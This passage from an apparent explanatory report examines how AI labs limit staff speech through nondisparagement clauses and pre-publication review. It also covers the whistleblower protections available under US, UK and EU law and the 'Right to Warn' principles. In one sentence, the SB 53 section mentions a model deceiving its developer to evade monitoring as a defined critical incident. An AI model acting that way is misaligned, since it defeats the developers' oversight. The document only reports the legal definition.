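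No nondisparagement terms for AI researchers at xAI, Meta or Microsoft appear to be public. They may still exist, since OpenAI's were unknown for years. Meta has used such clauses elsewhere in the company. In March 2025 it used a 2017 severance agreement to persuade an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company.

### Does an unenforced clause do any harm?

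Google has argued only briefly for its position in public, but one can make a fuller case. If the company never invokes the clause, no former employee loses money or goes to court over it. New recruits don't sign it, so it will slowly disappear as people leave. Changing every old contract would take legal work and might lead staff to reopen other terms. On this view, the petition asks Google to spend time on a clause that has no practical effect.

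One of the anonymous employees gave the staff's answer: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The employee was talking about whether a court would uphold the clause, but the same argument applies to a clause that Google could enforce and says it won't, because if the company never uses it in court, it can only worry the people who signed it.

The assurance also leaves a good deal to worry about. As reported, it covers former employees, so a current employee who criticises Google may still face discipline. It is a statement of what Google does now, while the ban has no end date. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that new managers will abandon the assurance. Over a 30-year career the chance that this happens at least once is:

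1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

The 1% figure is invented, and even if Google changed its policy, it might not sue any particular person. But Wynn-Williams's clause was more than seven years old when Meta invoked it. Google could remove the doubt with a short letter waiving the clause. Administrative difficulty is a weak excuse, because OpenAI wrote to its former staff within a week of Piper's first report.

Google might reply that it wants to keep the clause for extreme cases, such as a former executive who disparages its products on behalf of a rival. That would be a real reason, but it would mean the clause is not dormant, and staff would be right to wonder which other cases Google considers extreme. If there are no cases in which Google would enforce the clause, it gives up nothing by removing it.

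The employee's explanation is still too strong as an account of motive, because a clause can frighten people even if nobody meant it to. Lawyers copy clauses from old templates, and companies rarely give up a legal right unless someone makes them. McCandlish described Anthropic's terms as standard, and Google's may have the same origin.

It is harder to establish whether this one does. The two employees who spoke to the Post feared retaliation, but a manager can retaliate by holding back a promotion with or without a nondisparagement clause. Dozens of people cared enough to join a discussion, but people who had never thought about the clause would have stayed away. Liguori criticised Google in several interviews within weeks of resigning, and none of the coverage mentions legal action against her. It is unclear whether her contract contained the clause, but if it did, her example might reassure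 colleagues more than any statement from a spokesperson.

Nanda's experience is better evidence that an unenforced clause has some effect. He reported no threat from Anthropic, yet he kept the agreement secret until others had raised the subject, and he published his criticism only after the company released him. He may take promises seriously, as many people do, and a company can rely on that without suing anyone.

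## What the law protects, and the right to warn that staff have asked for

Laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union override contracts that would stop an employee from making certain reports, and a company can break some of these laws just by asking an employee to agree to one. Most of these laws cover reports to an official about a breach of the law. Lab researchers often worry instead that their employer is doing something dangerous but legal, and that the public ought to know. In June 2024 a group of them asked the labs for the right to raise such concerns publicly.

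### Reports to the securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the sale of shares and other investments in the United States. Its Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible violation of securities law. That includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact. The only exception is for agreements that protect certain information about a lawyer's representation of a client.

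The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. It covers possible violations, but only of securities law. A researcher could report a lab that told investors it had tested a model for four weeks when it had tested for one. If the lab had told investors the truth about its one-week test, it probably would not have broken securities law, however dangerous the model was.

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, a follow-up letter of 1 July urged the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce the rules swiftly and aggressively. The letter became public later that month. The main allegation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*,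 was that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses did not exempt disclosures to the SEC. The whistleblowers' lawyers also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law that lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law.

Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint and wrote to Sam Altman, worried that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" (Grassley, 2024). A lawyer for the whistleblowers said the SEC had responded to them, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No outcome seems to have become public since.

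The complaint looks strong on paper, because the rule covers attempts to impede a report and the exit papers that Vox published did not mention the SEC. Companies have also had trouble challenging the rule itself. National Law Review's *Still More Whether SEC Exceeded Its Authority Adopting Rule 21F-17* describes a decision in which a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person". But even a complete victory over OpenAI would only have freed people to report to the SEC, not to speak publicly, such as in a blog post.

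### The hospital case

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal labour law, has restricted nondisparagement clauses because Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to organise and to act together over pay and working conditions. *McLaren Macomb*, decided in February 2023, concerned a Michigan hospital that offered severance pay to eleven workers it was laying off. In return, they had to promise never to make statements that could "disparage or harm the image" of the hospital, and to tell no one the terms except a spouse or professional adviser.

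The Board held that merely offering such an agreement was unlawful. According to the NLRB's summary of the decision, *Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements*, the Board reasoned that the offer is itself an attempt to deter employees from using their rights, when they may feel they have no choice. A month later, the Board's general counsel explained which clauses might survive. One example was a ban limited to statements that the employee knows are false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth, according to the law firm Venable's review of the case, *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026).

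OpenAI's exit papers contained much the same two clauses as the hospital's. The judge who first heard the hospital case applied an older standard that was more favorable to employers. He found the severance terms lawful, partly because they did not affect employees' "previously accrued benefits", as quoted in the Sixth Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024). OpenAI had threatened that kind of benefit, so its papers might have failed under either standard.

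*McLaren Macomb* is now at risk of being overruled. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the Board's order, but on the narrower ground that the offers were coercive because the hospital had also bypassed the workers' union. In February 2025, a new acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on acceptable clauses. Venable reported that in April 2026 two Board members applied the decision only because there were not yet three votes to overrule it.

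The Board now has a 3–1 Republican majority. In August its general counsel, Crystal Carey, disclosed that she had asked it to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in the *Valley Radiology* case, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026). Her memo, published by the NLRB, lists the request under "Severance Agreements (and other Employment Agreements)", so a reversal might also affect clauses that people sign when they join. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported that the enlarged majority had overturned its first precedent, on employees' outbursts. The Board does not appear to have overruled *McLaren Macomb* yet, and Jackson Lewis (2026) advises that the decision controls until it does.

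AI researchers would probably lose little if it no longer applied. Section 7 covers working conditions, which don't usually include whether a model is safe for the public. A group of testers who complained about 90-hour weeks before a launch would have a good claim, but a single tester who complained that the launch endangered strangers would have a poor one. The Act also excludes supervisors, who include many of the senior people who know most about release decisions.

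### California's rules for employers

California restricts nondisparagement terms. Under section 12964.5 of its Government Code, as reproduced by the legal database Casemine, a clause that limits what employees may reveal about workplace conditions is unenforceable unless it includes a sentence preserving their right to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. The prescribed wording covers harassment, discrimination and "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". Similar limits apply to separation agreements, and the employer must give a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline could have narrowly met that requirement.

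Unusually, an employee may use this right in public. But it covers only conduct that appears unlawful, so it doesn't help someone who thinks a lawful test was too short. Guidance from the California Civil Rights Department (2022) confirms that employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information unrelated to unlawful acts.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, goes further by covering some dangers that break no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. SB 53 followed within months and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

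The central test is in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. As reproduced by the legal site FindLaw, it bars a developer from using a contract to silence a "covered employee", or retaliating against one, if the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either of two things:

- what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk; or
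- the developer has violated SB 53's own requirements, such as those on publishing and following a safety framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists the kinds of incident that count, including expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. A chatbot that encouraged thousands of separate users to harm themselves would probably fall outside the definition, because the injuries would not come from one incident.

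The law covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role who has the power to investigate, but not to journalists or the public. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public", but an employee who relied on that description and spoke publicly could be left without the law's protection.

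The same article makes a better point about who is covered. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, they also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. A member of the team that tests for such behaviour is covered, but it is less clear whether the engineer who trains the model is, even though the engineer may be the first to notice something wrong.

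The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope of the protections ambiguous, but finds that all employees are protected when they report a violation of SB 53. Only the covered group is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The rules also apply only to people whose employment contracts are governed by California law, which leaves out DeepMind's staff in London.

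Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a whistleblower who sues successfully can recover legal fees.

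The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would widen some of these protections. It would protect current and former workers, including contractors, who tell a federal agency, Congress or their employer about a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. No contract could waive that right. There is no sign that Congress has passed the bill. Even if it did, or put the same terms into a broader AI bill, those terms would not protect someone who went to the public.

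### Britain and the European Union

British law gives more protection to people who speak in public. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer that "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". This applies to both employment contracts and settlements, even after the worker has left.

To qualify, the worker must disclose information and reasonably believe both that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed failings. Most of the listed failings involve lawbreaking, but danger to anyone's health or safety also counts, even if nobody has broken the law. The conditions are easiest to meet when the worker tells the employer or a suitable regulator. A worker who tells the public must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially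 true, not act for personal gain, and act reasonably in the circumstances. The worker must normally have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law relaxes this last condition for exceptionally serious failings.

DeepMind employees are petitioning Google over their nondisparagement clause. Google could not use the clause against a disclosure that met these conditions, whatever its policy on enforcement. The clause can still cover ordinary criticism, and employees have to guess before they speak whether a tribunal would find that what they said met the conditions.

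A bare opinion such as "this release is reckless" won't qualify for protection because it contains hardly any information, unlike "the lab cut this test from four weeks to one". The danger must also be present or "likely", which an appeal tribunal has read as more probable than not. A researcher who put the chance of a disaster at 2% would have to argue that exposing people to that chance already endangers them. That is a sensible argument about biological weapons, but the first person to rely on it would be taking a risk.

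The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A worker can go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually three months, or if the worker has reason to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. No agreement can waive these rights.

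The directive requires a breach, but its definition of a breach includes conduct that technically complies with a rule while defeating its purpose. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A reckless release is therefore less likely to be lawful in the EU.

### A lawful release that looks reckless

Suppose a lab plans to release a model that gives amateurs some help in making a dangerous virus. The lab has run every test that the law and its own safety framework require, and the result is just under the framework's limit. A researcher on the testing team thinks the limit is far too high, tells the managers and loses the argument. The researcher wants to post the test results online, with an explanation of why the release is a mistake.

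| Law | Who may hear the report | Must someone have broken the law? | Does it protect the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | Yes, possibly: securities law | No |
| US labour law | Anyone, including the public | No, but it must concern working conditions | Very unlikely |
| California's nondisparagement limits | Anyone, including the public | Yes, as far as the employee has reason to believe | No |
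| SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the lab | Not if a covered employee reports a catastrophic danger | No |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Employer and regulators; the public under stricter conditions | Not if health or safety is in danger | Possibly |
| EU directive | Employer and authorities; the public under stricter conditions | Yes, or have defeated the law's purpose | Only if the release undermines the AI Act |

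In San Francisco, the researcher could probably report the results to the attorney general despite the contract, since testers are covered employees and a virus could easily harm more than 50 people. Publishing the same results in a blog post would breach the confidentiality agreement, and no American law in the table would excuse it. A post that left out the results would avoid that breach, but it could still violate a nondisparagement clause if the researcher had signed one. The First Amendment would not protect the researcher from the lab, because it restrains the government and not private employers.

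There is a reasonable case for sending people to officials first, because an official can check the claim against the lab's records and keep dangerous details secret, which a newspaper reader can't. But if the release is lawful, the attorney general may have no power to stop it. In that case the researcher would be protected from retaliation for warning an official who can't act, and the people who might change the law wouldn't hear the warning.

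What staff can report depends partly on what their lab has promised. A developer that breaks its published safety framework may violate SB 53, and any employee can report a violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most of the twelve frameworks they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. A one-week test breaks a promise of four weeks of testing, but whether it breaks a promise of "appropriate" testing is a matter of opinion. A vague framework therefore gives staff fewer violations to report and is harder for outsiders to check.

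### The four principles of the "Right to Warn" letter

The letter of June 2024 was an attempt to get from employers what the law did not provide. Its signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
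2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise these concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

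The fourth principle is the radical one. The signatories wanted staff to stay free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed. They accepted that staff should use that process first once it did, and that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

Labs have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI dropped its clause and Anthropic now promises that its own will not impede safety warnings, though Google has kept its older London contracts. SB 53 gives legal force to part of the second principle by requiring an anonymous channel that leads indirectly to the board. But the law does not require a channel to an independent organisation, and its description of who may use the internal channel does not mention former employees.

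### Objections to the letter

One complaint about the letter was that the signatories had asked for the right to reveal things without showing that they had much to reveal. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), a response in the technology newsletter Platformer, noted that Daniel Kokotajlo made only one specific allegation in the accompanying *New York Times* article, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer also suggested that the signatories' contracts forbade them from saying more.

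That reply is fair about internal evidence, because most former OpenAI staff still owed the company confidentiality, even though they were free to criticise it by then. But the reply doesn't answer Platformer's other complaint, that letters of this kind contain surprisingly little about what safe development would look like in practice. No contract prevented the signatories from describing that. They may have kept the letter narrow so that people with different views on safety could all sign it, but this made the letter easier for sceptics to dismiss.

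Trade secrets are a harder problem because the third principle protects them, while the fourth would let an employee publish confidential information. A test result can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, and companies have an interest in calling embarrassing facts trade secrets. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal's law-review article about biased algorithms, argues that whistleblower protection can counter the secrecy that companies claim over their software. It cites Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his nondisclosure agreements to reveal how Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. His account led to federal inquiries.

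Wylie's case is a good argument for an exception, but his disclosure turned out well and others might not. A researcher who publishes details of how a model helped with a virus may give them to someone who wants to use them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act deals with this by letting the whistleblower tell an official or a lawyer in confidence. For AI, the official would need enough technical knowledge to judge the claim, which is presumably why the signatories wanted an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

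A lab could also object that the fourth principle lets the employee decide when "other processes have failed". Someone who has lost an internal argument may sincerely think the process failed, even though the managers listened and disagreed. If staff could then publish without consequences, managers would probably share less with them, and fewer people would know enough to object. Anthropic has already narrowed access to its full risk reports because some of the material was too sensitive.

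This is a strong objection to the principle as written, but a clearer trigger would answer much of it. A lab could promise not to retaliate if the employee had reported to an outside body and waited three months, as the EU directive generally requires, with an exception for imminent danger. But the model would often be on sale before the three months were over, so much would depend on how readily the lab accepted that a danger was imminent.

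Labs may reply that internal channels make public disclosure unnecessary. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline when the letter appeared, and a spokeswoman said that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate". A hotline is useful when managers do not know about a problem, but much less useful when they know and have decided to go ahead, as in the virus example. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only eight people have seen a test result, a report that quotes it must have come from one of them, and managers will first suspect anyone who recently argued about it.

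Who hears the complaint also matters. Seven of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' assessment scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The scores measure what companies commit to in their frameworks, so some may have auditors or a risk officer in place without mentioning them. Still, unless a colleague has used the channel before, an employee deciding whether to trust it knows little more than what the company has written down.

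### The labs' own policies on raising concerns

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is the broadest published policy, since it covers safety as well as ordinary misconduct. Anthropic's published rules cover only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but its promises on those breaches are stronger because they come with the written commitment about nondisparagement terms. Anthropic's rules don't cover an employee who thinks the scaling policy itself is too weak, like the researcher in the virus example, because that employee has no breach to report.

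In its public code of conduct, Google tells employees to speak up if they see something they think isn't right. The code covers the whole company, and Google does not appear to have published a separate policy for DeepMind staff who think a model is dangerous. None of the three companies seems to have publicly accepted the fourth principle.

There is little independent grading of these policies. In the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after the scandal over its exit papers, so bad publicity may explain the decision better than unusual openness. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' entire safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic ranked first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere,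 a developer of AI for businesses, scored 8%. Because these scores cover so many criteria, they are weak evidence of how a company treats an employee who complains.

Both exercises grade documents. It would be more useful to know how many concerns staff raised in a year, how many changed a decision, and whether the people who raised them still work at the lab. A lab's directors should learn some of this from the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires, but the law does not make the lab publish them.

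## Review of papers, talks and posts before they appear

Pre-publication review affects far more people than whistleblower law does, because most lab researchers want to publish papers and need the company's approval to do so, while few will ever report their employer to a regulator. Review is hard to study from outside because a refused paper normally stays in the company. Most of the evidence on refusals comes from staff who talked to reporters, often anonymously, and no lab seems to have published a count.

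### The path of a draft

Suppose a researcher has drafted a paper on how often the lab's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. A manager first judges whether the work is sound. Lawyers look for trade secrets and sentences that could hurt the company in court. Security staff look for details that would help an attacker. Policy staff consider how a regulator would read the paper, and communications staff how a journalist would. Any of them may approve the draft, ask for edits, delay it or reject it.

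This path is a composite, and no lab has publicly confirmed every step. The security check in particular is an inference from the reasons labs give for secrecy. Current and former staff, internal documents and company statements support the parts below.

| Step or outcome | Where there is a record of it |
|---|---|
| Check for trade secrets | Google, 2020 |
| Talks with legal, policy and public relations staff before work on a listed topic begins | Google, 2020 |
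| Questionnaire that sorts projects by risk | Google, 2021 |
| Several separate approvals | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
| Extra round of review | Google, 2020; Meta, 2025 |
| Request for a different tone | Google, 2020 |
| Delay of up to six months | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
| Refusal | Google, 2020; Google DeepMind, 2025 |

People who worked at OpenAI have described review there as burdensome but have not described its stages. Little seems to be public about how Anthropic or xAI reviews papers.

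Talks and interviews need a different kind of control, because nobody can edit a live answer. The company has to decide beforehand who speaks and about what, which is why Google wants staff to ask before they accept an engagement on its behalf. Slides can go through the same review as a paper, but the questions afterwards can't. (Launch announcements are different again, since communications staff write much of the text themselves.)

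Personal posts usually get the lightest review. Google's code of conduct, for example, doesn't require approval for each one. Posts are also quick to publish. When Timnit Gebru left Google in a dispute over a paper, members of her team criticised the company on Twitter, according to Fortune (2021). A paper making the same criticism would have needed the company's approval. Staff therefore have the most freedom in posts, though posts have little room for evidence to support their claims.

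### Google's "sensitive topics"

In 2020 Google added a second round of review for papers on certain subjects, as Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) revealed that December. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing topics such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or gender. Insurance Journal carried the same story as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), which also lists China, Iran, Israel, COVID-19, the oil industry, insurance, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

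A paper on any of these subjects could cause trouble for Google, though the subjects otherwise have little in common. According to an internal page quoted by Dave and Dastin, the reporters on the story, "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". An ethical issue might be harm to the people whose data a study uses, which most readers would want a reviewer to catch, whereas a reputational issue is harm to Google. The same procedure dealt with both, so an author asked for changes could not easily tell which concern was behind the request.

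Reuters reported that Google asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager who read a study of content recommendation shortly before publication told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from "the real challenges". People outside a field often rely on tone to judge how serious a finding is, so a reviewer can make a result look minor without deleting anything. Three papers is a small number compared with Google's output, but Reuters could count only the cases that somebody described to it.

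The best-known dispute was over Gebru's paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote it with colleagues and outside academics. Google executives demanded that she retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she and her co-authors had ignored too much relevant work and had submitted the paper without waiting for reviewers' comments. Gebru says Google then fired her by email, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

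Any academic reviewer might have made Dean's complaint about missing research, and it may have been fair. But it doesn't explain the second option Google offered, because taking the Google names off would have fixed none of the paper's faults. Outsiders could then have read the argument without learning that some of Google's own specialists agreed with it, and this agreement was arguably the most informative thing about the paper. The paper appeared in March 2021 anyway.

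Google lost some trust among other scientists because of the dispute. VentureBeat's *Google's new AI ethics lead calls for more diplomatic conversation* reported that some AI researchers pledged not to review papers from Google Research until the company changed. Inside Google, a group of researchers sent management demands for new policies and different leaders.

In response, Google executives promised at a staff meeting in February 2021 to change its review procedure before July, according to Dastin and Dave's *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021). Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said that teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and that most papers would need no extra vetting, as BusinessLIVE reported in *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Google's *2021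 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) later said that the company had revised its review "to increase consistency and transparency".

A questionnaire makes review more predictable, because an author can see in advance which answers will lead to more scrutiny. This also makes it easier for authors to avoid some topics. Google gave no figures on how many papers it had changed or refused before the reform, so outsiders can't tell whether the number fell.

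### Two accounts from OpenAI in 2024

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on how to prepare for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave several reasons and said it was hard to rank them. One was that OpenAI had become "so high-profile, and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles" that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy, but he wrote that for him "the constraints have become too much".

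This is good evidence that review at OpenAI was burdensome. Brundage had worked under the rules, and he had no obvious wish to hurt the company, since the same post encourages people to work there. His account is weaker evidence of censorship. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say", which goes further than the post does. Brundage complained of too many reviewers and too little time, and he gave no example of a conclusion that OpenAI had forbidden. However, Sam Altman commented on drafts of the post, and readers cannot know whether his comments changed anything.

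Brundage also left because he expected people to discount what he said about AI policy for as long as OpenAI paid him. Reforming the review procedure would not have changed that. Warnings about fast progress, in particular, sound like advertising when they come from a company that sells AI. OpenAI's spokesperson wished him well in his independent research and, in the statement Meyer quotes, did not dispute his account of the constraints.

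Two months earlier, in an interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said that "the communications and lobbying wings of OpenAI" had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Kokotajlo believed that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". A company spokesperson replied that "rigorous debate" about risks was crucial, but did not address who reviewed papers.

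Kokotajlo's remark alone would not be strong evidence, because he named no paper, had left in April, and was already in open conflict with OpenAI. Brundage's remark makes it stronger, because the two men left on very different terms and both described a company in which more people had a say over each publication. Only Kokotajlo said which departments those people came from.

Leaders can also object after a paper has appeared. In 2023 Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. An employee who heard about this would have learned what kind of paper the chief executive disliked, whatever the written policy allowed.

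### Delays at DeepMind and a new check at Meta

Google DeepMind had long been known for open research, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had become much stricter about publishing. The story was based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the summary in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), certain papers now had to wait six months, and authors had to get several approvals.

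According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind acknowledged that its publication policy had changed after it merged with Google Brain, another Google AI group, in 2023, but said it still shared a great deal with other scientists. The reported motive was competition, since Google had invested heavily in its Gemini models and papers from its own staff could help rivals improve theirs.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claim that the papers held back included work showing weaker performance by Google's models. Competition is a poor reason to withhold a bad score, though it explains why a company would withhold a new training method. A paper showing that Gemini does worse than a rival on some test would give customers and regulators useful information without helping the rival build a better model.

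DeepMind also reportedly blocked work on weaknesses in competitors' models, partly to avoid looking hostile. A short delay would be normal, because researchers who find a security flaw usually give the affected company time to fix it. A refusal leaves users of the rival model unaware of a risk that DeepMind knows about. The case suggests that review doesn't always favour the lab conducting it, since the paper would have embarrassed a competitor. If several labs did the same for one another, the public would hear less about the flaws in all of their models.

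One researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer", since scientists find their next job largely through what they have published. For some, the ban was the direct reason they left, so the people who stay may be those who mind the limits least.

Later that year, members of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, learned that their papers would need additional review, The Information reported. Meta had been pushing the group to contribute more to products and to spend less time sharing research that competitors could use. The change bothered Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, enough that he told colleagues in September that perhaps he should resign as its chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* adds that he was also reacting to Meta's choice of someone else as chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab.

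A Meta spokesperson answered, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", as quoted in heise online's *FAIR*. That may be accurate, since nobody in these reports describes a specific paper that Meta refused, and the rule was only weeks old. But extra review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them even if Meta refuses none.

### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on the harm AI might do to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, including that of Tom Cunningham, who left in September. His parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging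 Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Cunningham, who now works at METR, declined to comment to WIRED.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had signed OpenAI's exit letters, replied in an internal memo that hard subjects were not off limits. He argued that OpenAI should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems, because it was the leading company putting AI into the world and not just a research institution.

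This argument has some merit, because a company that warns of mass job losses while selling the technology that causes them can expect to be asked what it plans to do. But Kwon's rule has a drawback if it affects when a study comes out. Some problems have no solution yet, or only one that a government could carry out. If a paper has to wait until OpenAI can offer a remedy, studies of the problems OpenAI cannot fix will be delayed longest, and policymakers would probably want to see those first.

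OpenAI said that it had only expanded the team's scope. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* also reports the company's position that its economists still publish rigorous analysis. Both sides could be right, because a team with a wider scope can publish plenty of sound work and still leave some unpublished. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* mentions one recent result, that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. One favorable finding doesn't show whether others were withheld. An outsider would need a list of the studies the team started and what happened to each.

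The reporting line may matter more than any single paper. The economists belonged to Brundage's group until 2024, then moved under the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. A research director can argue as an equal with policy staff who only review a paper, but a director who reports to the head of policy has to go over their boss's head to win the argument, and few people want to do that over one paper.

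### Google's responsibility team moves to global affairs

Google announced a similar but larger change in August 2026. About 90 people who worked on AI responsibility would leave DeepMind for global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the move in early September. According to Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users.

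Staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to move to research groups staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

In 2024 Google had made a move in the other direction. In *Building for our AI future*, it said that it was shifting responsible-AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The staff who objected in 2026 feared losing that closeness, and in its new explanation Google does not say how they will keep it.

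OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that an earlier Google ethics team, Responsible Innovation, also sat within global affairs until Google restructured it. None of the coverage mentions a new rule on what the 90 people may publish, and they moved only three months ago. The worry is about incentives, because a tester who finds that Gemini gives too much help with a pathogen now works in the same organisation as the people who must persuade governments that Gemini is safe.

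### What a filter does to the published record

No one in these cases described an order to publish false results. But review can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true.

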